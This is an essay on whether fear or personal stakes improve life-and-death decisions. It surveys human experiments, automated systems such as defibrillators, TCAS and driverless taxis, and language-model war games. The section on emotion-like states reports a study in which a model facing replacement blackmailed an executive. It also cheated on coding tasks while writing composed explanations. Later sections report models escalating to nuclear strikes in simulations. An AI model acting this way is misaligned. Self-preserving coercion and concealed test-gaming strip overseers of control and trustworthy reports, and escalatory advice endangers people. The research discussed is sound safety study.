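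Evolution may have reached a similar solution. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that vomiting, pain and anxiety do little harm, while the dangers they guard against could be catastrophic, so a well-adjusted body will produce many false alarms. Likewise, a doctor who biopsies patients right at the 2% threshold will find cancer in only one out of 51. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* treats anxious people as having a low threshold for accepting that a threat is present. A forager with a low threshold sometimes wastes a few calories reacting to a predator that isn't there, but is less likely to ignore a real one.

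If anxiety works this way, programmers can easily copy it. Like a soldier's dread of killing an innocent person, it would also change the criterion but not the sensitivity. Nesse points out that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, but anxiety leads to better information only when it makes someone go and look.

### What high stakes do to performance

If having something to lose improved people's judgement, they should do better when more depends on the result. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in 2002 with 87 people in a rural Indian town. Each person played six games of memory, dexterity or ingenuity, such as repeating a sequence of coloured lights or fitting nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. The experimenters randomly assigned each person a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The largest prize was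 nearly as much as the average person in rural India spent in a month.

The players offered the largest prizes did worst. They won 19.5% of the money available to them, compared with 35.4% for players offered the smallest prizes and 36.7% for those offered the middle ones. None of them finished the quarter-circle puzzle fast enough to win the full prize, though a quarter to a third of the other players did.

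In a second experiment, 24 MIT students did two tasks, once for up to $30 and once for up to $300. The larger sum made them worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten, but better at pressing two keys in alternation, which takes effort but very little thought. In a third experiment, students in Chicago had a minute to solve three anagrams. They solved an average of 1.16 in private and 0.67 in front of the group, although the pay was the same. Ariely and colleagues suggest that pressure makes people think consciously about skills that are normally automatic, narrows their attention, and distracts them.

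Enke and colleagues found less harm from high stakes, but hardly any benefit. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that reliably cause reasoning errors, including the mammogram puzzle. Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them. Students offered the larger bonus took about 40% longer to answer. In five of the six tasks they were wrong about as often as the others, and their error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. They did slightly better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that people can reject if they think again. The 68 researchers who tried to predict the results had expected performance to rise by an average of 25% when the bonus went from ordinary to very large.

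The stakes slowed people down, as anxiety does, but this mostly didn't help. A second look can correct a hasty mistake, but not one that comes from not knowing how to combine a test result with a base rate. A doctor who thinks a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer will probably still think so when frightened.

Participants in both experiments, though, risked only missing a bonus, and their mistakes could not kill a patient. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, describes the research on threat and complex decisions as mixed, and attributes this partly to experiments in which the threat is unrelated to the decision and only distracts from it. The money experiments avoid that problem because the prize depended on the answers, but they used a reward instead of a threat.

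### Patients who kept betting

Antonio Damasio's patients supplied the best evidence that people need emotion to decide, but he also helped run an experiment in which such patients did better than healthy people. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 15 patients who had damage to brain regions involved in emotion to 19 healthy people and seven patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss, which would either lose it or return $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best strategy was to bet every time. Someone who did so had only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than $20.

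The patients with emotional damage bet in 83.7% of rounds, and healthy people in 57.6%. Both groups began by betting often, but healthy people became more cautious as the game went on. Losing had the strongest effect on them. After a lost bet they took the next one only 40.5% of the time, while the patients did so 85.2% of the time, much as they did after a win. The patients finished with $25.70 on average and healthy people with $22.80. (The seven other patients ended with just $20.07 despite betting slightly more often than healthy people, so they must have been unlucky with the coin. How often people bet is the better measure.)

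This is good evidence that a painful loss can put people off a gamble they ought to take, but much weaker evidence that the patients were good at deciding. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where the tempting decks lose money. Someone who takes risks regardless of what happened last time will do well in the coin game and badly on the Iowa task. Shiv and colleagues also raise the possibility that emotion hinders people when they know the odds, as everyone did from the start of the coin game, and helps when they have to discover them.

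### Bomb-disposal operators

People who defuse bombs have more to lose from a mistake than almost any overseer of a machine. Rachman (1982), in *Development of Courage in Military Personnel in Training and Performance in Combat*, studied British bomb-disposal soldiers in Northern Ireland, who dealt with 31,273 incidents between 1969 and September 1981. Seventeen of the soldiers died. About one in four received a decoration for gallantry.

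In a laboratory, Rachman, Cox and colleagues had some of the decorated men and equally experienced undecorated operators make difficult discriminations under threat of an electric shock. In the harder half of the test, the decorated men's hearts beat more slowly than the others'. But the two groups described similar feelings and performed equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the calmer men made better decisions.

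The reports from the field are more informative. In the fullest sample, nearly two thirds of operators felt significant fear at some stage of their tour. Virtually all the operators did the job well, including those who never felt such fear, so fear plainly wasn't necessary for good work and didn't prevent it. The risk of being blown up didn't guarantee care either. A small majority of operators said they had made at least one major error during their tour, and the weakness they reported most often was a tendency to cut corners.

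A later study tested 28 operators before they left. According to Rachman (1990), in *Second Year Report*, the two who later won decorations had anxiety scores of 58 and 59, against an average of 147.5 for the whole group. The researchers had marked four operators as unlikely to act courageously, because they were anxious and their hearts raced. Two of the four performed below average, one failed the final training course and one had an excellent tour. These groups are very small, and the performance ratings came from superior officers, who may have admired calmness for its own sake (one of the reports was "Excellent, especially calm").

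Rachman found that training gives people skill and confidence, and that fear fades after a success or two. If he is right, operators are often calm because they are competent, which makes it even harder to treat calm as the cause of good performance.

### Anxious teenagers and traders who feel their hearts

Some evidence in anxiety's favour comes from William Lee, Michael Wadsworth and Matthew Hotopf, who used a survey that had followed 5,362 people born in Britain in 1946. *Don’t worry, anxiety has its benefits* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that 0.1% of those whose teachers had judged them anxious at 13 died in accidents before they were 25, compared with 0.72% of the others. Anxiety at 15, and the teenagers' own answers to a questionnaire at 16, gave similar patterns. After 25 the advantage reversed, because anxious people died of illness more often.

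The relative difference is large, but even at the higher rate, the whole survey would have had fewer than 40 accidental deaths, so a few more or fewer could change the difference a lot. It also isn't clear that the anxious teenagers were better at judging danger, since they may have spent less time on motorcycles. Staying at home is a sensible way to avoid a crash, but a doctor or judge can't avoid a case in the same way, because someone has to decide it.

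Avoidance can also prevent learning. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* takes the same view of anxiety as a threshold and explains how sensible learning can set that threshold badly. An animal that has bad luck early on may stop taking a certain kind of risk and so never learn that the risk is small. A reviewer who rejects every doubtful application would have the same problem, as would a program that learned only from the applications it approved.

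Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, studied a different kind of feeling, the awareness of one's own body. They tested 18 male hedge fund traders who bought and sold within seconds, minutes or at most hours, and were paid a share of their own profits. When asked to count their heartbeats without touching their chest or a pulse, the traders scored 78.2 on average, while 48 men of similar age who didn't trade scored 66.9. Traders with higher scores tended to make more money and to have lasted longer in the business. Beginners scored 68.7, about the same as non-traders, and those with more than eight years' experience scored 85.3. This fits the idea that people who can't sense these signals don't last as traders.

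A result from 18 people could have many other explanations. Kandasamy and colleagues say that their study could not establish causation, and they discuss the possibility that successful traders have more time for the gym, which improves both their fitness and their heartbeat counting. Scores on a second heartbeat test, in which the traders judged whether a series of tones matched their pulse, didn't predict anything. People can also do well at counting if they know roughly how fast a heart beats, although the 16 medical students among the non-traders, who should have known this, scored only 65.9. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* gives the result more weight, but says that without other research on the brain the correlation could have been a fluke.

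Even if the finding holds up, it concerns how well people notice their bodies at rest, and someone can notice a steady heart as easily as a racing one. The experienced traders' heart rates and levels of the stress hormone cortisol were no higher than the beginners'. If the experienced traders' gut feelings do help, it is probably by summarising patterns they have seen before and can't put into words. This would give them information that anxiety about the outcome doesn't provide.

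### Arkin's case for fearless robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they would feel neither fear nor anger. He cited a survey by the US Army's mental health advisers in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the troops agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Soldiers who reported a lot of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. Arkin also worried that people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe, and mentioned the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter.

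His best argument is about self-preservation. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to find out whether an approaching driver is a bomber may die. A robot can wait, because the army risks losing only the robot. Under the threshold rule, if killing an innocent driver is exactly as bad as losing a soldier, the soldier should fire when the chance of an attack exceeds 50%. If losing the robot is only a hundredth as bad as killing the driver, the robot should hold fire until the chance exceeds 99%. This assumes that nobody else is near the checkpoint and that the robot can estimate the chance of an attack, which is often the hardest part.

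One objection is that fear and revulsion also hold people back. Joanna Wilson, for example, argues that killing ought to be hard to bear. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that a dictator could use emotionless robots against the population without fearing that the troops would change sides. Governments that expect few casualties of their own may also be quicker to start a war, even if their robots wait patiently at checkpoints.

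Arkin addressed restraint by proposing a software component that keeps a running total he called guilt. The total rises when the robot does more damage than predicted, and the robot loses access to its weapons as it rises. The robot needn't feel guilty for this to work. But it works only if the army wants it, because engineers could leave the component out or set the limit so high that the total never reaches it. A soldier's conscience is unreliable, as the survey shows, but commanders can't switch off conscience across a whole army with one software update.

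The severity of errors matters as well as their frequency. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* quotes the law professor Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon official, who said of people's record in deciding who should live or die that "we're horrible at it". The essay accepts that a machine might do better 99.99% of the time but still worries about the rest, because a sane person's mistakes have limits. Two simple pricing programs once kept responding to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million, and any bookseller would have stopped long before that. Armies have made worse errors with frightened and furious people at every level, so the essay may overstate how limited human mistakes are. But a fault in shared software affects every checkpoint that uses it, while a frightened gunner affects only one.

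### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models learn from human writing, and they have something that works a little like a mood. The argument so far has treated machines as having no emotions at all, which is still a fair description of a program that applies a threshold, but not of these models.

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard human anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was about 31 at first, rose to about 68 after prompts containing accounts of traumatic events, such as accidents and combat, and then fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. The questionnaire measures only what the model writes about itself. But in 2023, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues found that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, gave more biased answers to questions about people's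 age, race or gender after a prompt that made it describe feeling anxious.

For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded which patterns of internal activity went with each one. The patterns also appeared outside fiction. When a user mentioned having taken a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker as the researchers raised the stated dose to dangerous levels.

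The researchers then changed the patterns directly to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes while its written explanations still read as composed. However, weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if the model had become less hesitant.

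None of this shows that the model feels anything, and the researchers don't say that it does. But a language model that reads case files may respond to how distressing a file is as well as to the facts in it, which is the fault that people hoped to avoid by using a machine. The effects of "calm" and "nervous" also suggest that removing everything that resembles anxiety wouldn't necessarily improve this model's conduct, because something that works like nervousness seems to help restrain it.

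### Artificial fear

*Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025) proposes adding a "fear module" to clinical software, modelled loosely on the amygdala, a brain region that helps detect threats. The module would estimate the probability of harm, penalise choices that led to near misses in the past, and track the system's uncertainty. When the danger or uncertainty is too great, it would stop and call a doctor. The main example is an operation to clip a brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, where the software estimates a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding, with low confidence.

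The paper says that fear is a metaphor and that the module would have no emotions. It also claims that the module is much more than a risk calculation, but nearly all of its components are standard in risk calculation. So despite its title, the proposal supports the view that designers can make a system cautious without making it feel fear. The paper only describes a design and reports no results from patients or even from simulations.

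The paper also contains an instructive sign error. The module computes a score, U = w₁ × R − w₂ × B − w₃ × UQ, where R is the risk, B the expected benefit, UQ the uncertainty, and the w's are weights that clinicians can adjust. It calls the doctor when U falls below a set level. But as printed, a higher risk raises U and a larger benefit lowers it, so the module is less likely to call the doctor for a dangerous operation and more likely to call for a beneficial one. The paper's text makes clear that the module is meant to do the reverse, and swapping the signs of the first two terms would fix it. A surgeon who had learned the rule backwards would surely notice the mistake during the first operation, but the software would apply the formula as written.

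### Who sets the weights

The threshold rule requires someone to judge how bad each error is. Edge's *Caring Machines* argues that a decision requires wanting one outcome more than another, that wanting is an emotion, and that no formula can determine whether to prefer an apple or an orange. It concludes that a machine without feelings would never act, like a severely depressed patient who can't get out of bed. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with software agents that now work for hours. But the essay is right that the preferences have to come from outside the formula. People judge that a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, presumably because they care what happens to patients.

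If the probability of cancer is 7.8%, a biopsy is worth doing only if a miss is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A woman whose sister died of breast cancer and one who dreads surgery could reasonably disagree about whether it is. If the hospital has built a single ratio into its software, neither of them gets to choose, and they may not know there was a choice.

Anxious people can also give the wrong weight to different errors. A doctor who is afraid of being sued weighs the risk of a lawsuit as well as the harm a missed diagnosis would do to the patient, and so orders biopsies that do more harm than good. An official who wants to avoid a scandal makes the same mistake. People often fear what would happen to themselves, which may have little to do with what would happen to the person whose case they are deciding.

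Still, a person who feels uneasy may stop and ask whether the rule is right. Suppose somebody enters the weight on a missed cancer, relative to a false alarm, as 5 instead of 50. The threshold rises from 2% to about 17%, and the software clears every woman with a positive mammogram to go home, including 80 with cancer for every 10,000 women screened. It will keep doing this, because its decisions are correct according to the weights it was given. Designers can program it to stop and call someone when its advice differs sharply from doctors' past decisions, but they have to think of that in advance and decide how large a difference is worth a doctor's time.

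## How machines decide when lives are at stake and no person steps in

Some machines have made life-and-death decisions with preset weights for decades, long enough for researchers to count the mistakes.

### Defibrillators

A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers instead of pumping, and the patient will probably die within minutes unless an electric shock restores a normal rhythm. An automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall of many railway stations, lets a bystander give that shock. The bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device records the heart's electrical activity for several seconds. Its software measures features such as the speed, size and regularity of the signal's swings, and compares them with preset limits. It recommends a shock for ventricular fibrillation and some very fast rhythms, but not for a normal heartbeat or a flat line, which a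 shock can't correct.

Fully automatic defibrillators warn everyone to stand back and then deliver the shock. Semi-automatic models require the rescuer to press a button, so a person is formally in the loop. But most bystanders can't read a heart trace and press the button because the device recommends a shock. They contribute more by checking that the patient is unconscious and that nobody is touching him.

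Under goals that the American Heart Association published in 1997, an automated external defibrillator should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and withhold the shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms. The limit is stricter for normal rhythms because a shock to a healthy heart can start fibrillation, whereas a device that misses fibrillation gets another chance when it analyses the rhythm again about two minutes later.

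In 2017 Zijlstra and colleagues checked 3,310 heart-rhythm analyses made by automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrests in the Netherlands. The devices recognised 99% of clear ventricular fibrillation and withheld a shock for 98% of the rhythms that didn't need one. Of 1,091 recommendations to shock, 44 were wrong. Operators' mistakes caused 28 of these, and only two of the 44 led to a shock that changed the heart's rhythm.

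An earlier trial, published in 2004, trained volunteers at 993 North American sites such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, and gave defibrillators to a randomly chosen half of the sites. At the sites with defibrillators, 30 of 128 people whose hearts stopped survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. In a shopping centre the realistic alternative is to wait for an ambulance, so the trial didn't test the defibrillators' software against a cardiologist.

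### Aircraft that avoid each other and the ground

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft about once a second. It uses their distance and closing speed to estimate the time left before they pass. At cruising height, it issues an instruction to manoeuvre when about 35 seconds remain, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

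On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, was approaching a Boeing cargo aircraft at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, while maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order to descend. Both aircraft kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

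Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and the international rules of the time did not make clear enough which took priority. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way in January 2001. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures, and pilots must now follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS also had a weakness, because it kept directing the Boeing to descend after the Tupolev had failed to climb. Engineers later improved its ability to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft doesn't comply.

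This is a fairly specific case against giving a human the final decision. The controller felt the stakes as much as anyone could, but his information was older and less complete than the machine's, and he had no time to find out why they disagreed.

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that can take the controls to prevent a crash. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it is almost too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Its designers made it act this late so that it wouldn't interfere with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his jet dived faster than sound until the system pulled it out below 9,000 feet. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving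 more than ten pilots.

Narrow automatic systems can also kill. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, false readings triggered the software repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull the nose back up, and 346 people died. Nothing independently checked the sensor's readings, and the crews could not easily override the software. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly the software can act.

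### Waymo's driverless taxis

Driving is a much broader task. A car from Waymo, a sister company of Google, uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to locate other road users. It predicts where they may go and repeatedly chooses a path among them. Remote staff can send guidance when the software can't resolve a situation such as a blocked lane, but nobody approves the car's decision to brake for a child.

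Waymo reports about 220 million miles with no human driver up to March 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Compared with its estimate for human drivers, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or 47 fewer. So there were about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, there were also 306 fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 707 fewer that injured anyone, both reductions of 82%. (Alvarez gives 45 rather than 47 for the serious crashes, which makes little difference.)

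The human baseline is an estimate. Quartz (2026) wrongly describes it as a group of drivers travelling identical routes at the same time. Researchers count police-reported crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles on surface streets, not motorways, in the areas where Waymo operates, and divide by the estimated distance that such vehicles drove there. They then adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For some kinds of crash, they also add an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

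Some critics object that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. This matters more if a driverless taxi replaces a sober professional than if it replaces whoever would otherwise have driven. In an earlier study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars that have driver assistance, and still found that Waymo's had about 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply on a snowy mountain pass.

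Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only two or three in the whole period. Figures for single cities can mislead for the same reason. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's figures for Atlanta, where it had no serious crashes and human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But human drivers would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30). The reductions in Atlanta's airbag and injury crashes are better evidence because those crashes are more common.

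A low average can also hide a particular fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall. A mistake in its software can be repeated across the fleet, so it can endanger children at more bus stops than one human driver's mistake would.

None of these objections makes the overall result look like chance or an artifact of how crashes were counted. On familiar city streets, self-driving cars have been in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, even though the cars have no fear and the human drivers risk their own lives.

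### Drones that killed without a person's approval

Much less is documented about such decisions in war. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024. They had no video link or other connection to their operators, and their software was to identify and attack targets with no human involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* calls this "Terminator Mode", and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "Everything it sees will be killed". Small Wars Journal puts the reported deaths at two Russian soldiers, and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy's company hasn't repeated the test.

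If his account is right, the drones' software only had to find people, not distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the people who launched the drones had already decided that anyone in the area was a legitimate target. The two deaths therefore don't show that the drones could make that distinction. Without a video link, it's also hard to know what else they attacked or missed.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a second case, in which a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it during the flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On this account, the deaths resulted from a flying error rather than a decision by the software to kill them, and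 nobody was in a position to call off the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the case supports a binding treaty, on which governments are still divided. Two incidents are very little evidence of how accurate such weapons are, and armies have a reason to publicise successful attacks and keep quiet about the others.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from simulations by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. Both sides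 moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The lowest option was complete surrender, followed by smaller concessions, diplomatic pressure, conventional war, nuclear threats, tactical nuclear strikes on military targets and, at the top, an all-out attack on the opponent's cities. The simulation gave the models descriptions of the options but not the numerical values it attached to them.

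At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Three quarters of the games reached threats against cities, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne (2026) remarks in *Shall we play a game?*, his account for general readers, that the models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" about a full-scale nuclear war, although they had been reminded of what it would do.

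Payne suggests two possible explanations for this. The human taboo on nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, which would support the view that a decider needs something to lose. The taboo may also be weaker than it looks, because no crisis since 1945 has put enough pressure on it.

### How the games rewarded escalation

Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side won outright if it gained enough territory. A threat against the opponent's cities earned little unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so the first tactical strike made later threats more valuable. The models couldn't see the formula, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. Nuclear strikes also destroyed both sides' forces, but the score didn't count civilian deaths.

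Some of the scenarios put even more pressure on the models to use nuclear weapons. In one, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and the prompt included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader's government faced destruction, and the prompt included the advice that "all options must be considered". Under the threshold rule, a large enough loss from inaction justifies almost any action, and both prompts described such a loss. A model that launches a nuclear weapon in these scenarios may lack horror at doing so, or it may be playing the game as the prompt described it.

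The difference between games with and without deadlines was particularly large for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, where losing territory by a certain turn meant losing everything. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. It still suggests that testers could have approved this model if they had watched only open-ended games.

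The simulation also included accidents. Once a player chose a nuclear-level action, including mere signalling, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three rungs higher. An order to move tactical weapons forward could become a nuclear strike. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that they only escalated the conflict. They caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, though in one that action was already a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Because real accidents can escalate a crisis, the rule is a reasonable test of how players respond, but it is much less reasonable to count its results as the models' own choices.

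The 95% figure is also measured over whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves. If two players each used them in 10% of their moves, independently, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in 16 turns would be about 97% (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97). Moves in a crisis aren't independent, and even one strike is unacceptable, but models can refrain from nuclear strikes in most turns and still produce Payne's headline figure.

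### What people do in comparable games

No people played Payne's game, so we don't know how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Other war games with human players offer only a rough guide. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American government war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But in Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon game in 1983, limited nuclear strikes escalated into a general war that would have killed about half a billion people.

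According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, two groups of officials in the last years of the Obama administration considered a scenario in which Russia invades a Baltic state and uses one small nuclear weapon. The groups had similar information and the same human capacity for dread, but they reached opposite decisions. The deputies decided to respond with conventional forces and diplomacy. Their cabinet-level bosses chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had played no part in the attack.

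The closest direct comparison of models with people is a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and more than a hundred national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. Nuclear weapons were not among the options, so the study doesn't show whether people would have stopped short of the nuclear threshold that Payne's models crossed.

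People playing a war game in a seminar room know that no missiles will be launched. If they hold back more often than models do, fear for their own lives can't be the whole reason. They may be imagining the victims, following a norm, or thinking about what their colleagues will say.

### Repetitions with other models and rules

Before Payne's study, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that all five models they tested escalated in some form, though only rarely as far as nuclear weapons. Results from later experiments vary enormously with the rules used.

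League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Playing two nuclear powers in a border dispute, the AIs found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

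*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single questions based on 151 scenarios, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8–22%. The models were also inconsistent, which is a poor quality in an adviser even if most of its answers are cautious. All five runs of the same crisis question produced the same answer only 43% of the time.

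*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made the incentive to launch a nuclear strike as strong as possible. A model advised the only nuclear power in a board-game-like contest, on the final turn, with no risk of retaliation. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition, even when its side was already certain to win.

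When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a successor to the model in Payne's games, launched in 40% of runs with English prompts and in none with Japanese prompts. In a further test with English prompts, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut the launch rate from 93% to 37%. In the English runs without that instruction, the model launched 8% of the time when its reasoning contained moral words and 65% of the time when it didn't. Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and the words may accompany restraint without causing it. Still, the model's restraint varied with the language even though it had nothing to lose in either.

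Writers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts the models are trained on, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect the objectives of the game. Both probably matter. GPT-5.2's behaviour swung between experiments, which shows how much the set-up can affect a model. But when Touchent gave every model the same set-up, with English prompts and victory already certain, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and four of the other models always did.

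RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay, reports a more moderate pattern from hundreds of repeated simulations of wars involving the United States, China and Russia. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. This makes the simulations more credible as imitations of human strategists, whose judgement could still be wrong.

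### What separates the cases

The successful machines differ from the alarming ones in how well people can find out whether a decision was good. Having something at stake doesn't explain the difference, since none of these machines has anything to lose.

| System | Evidence about its decisions | How an error comes to light | Someone trying to defeat it | Agreement on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
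| Defibrillator | Thousands of recorded heart rhythms | An expert rereads the recording | No | Almost complete |
| Driverless taxi | 220 million miles | Crash reports | Rarely | Broad |
| Drone without a link | A few reported attacks | Often it doesn't | Yes | Disputed |
| Nuclear adviser | Simulations only | Nobody can be sure of the right answer | Yes | Disputed |

Frequent feedback lets engineers find faults and lets outsiders estimate how many remain. As a statistical rule, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Assessing 3,000 heart rhythms without error would put the rate below one in a thousand, but handling 21 simulated nuclear crises without error would put it only below one in seven. How closely those simulations resemble a real crisis would also be a guess.

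Even a long track record is less reliable when an adversary can adapt to the machine. If an army learns how a drone recognises fuel tanks, it can build decoys or move the real tanks beside a school, and the drone's past performance will only reflect how it did before the army adapted. Defibrillators don't have this problem because heart rhythms don't change to evade detection.

More data won't settle a dispute about what an automated system's goal should be. Nearly everyone wants a defibrillator to restart the heart, but people disagree about how many foreign civilians a government may kill to avoid losing a war. A simulation that awards points for territory has one answer built in. Giving a system a narrow task helps mainly because it makes both the goal and the error easier to specify, although a narrow system can still fail if it depends on a bad sensor, as happened with the 737 MAX.

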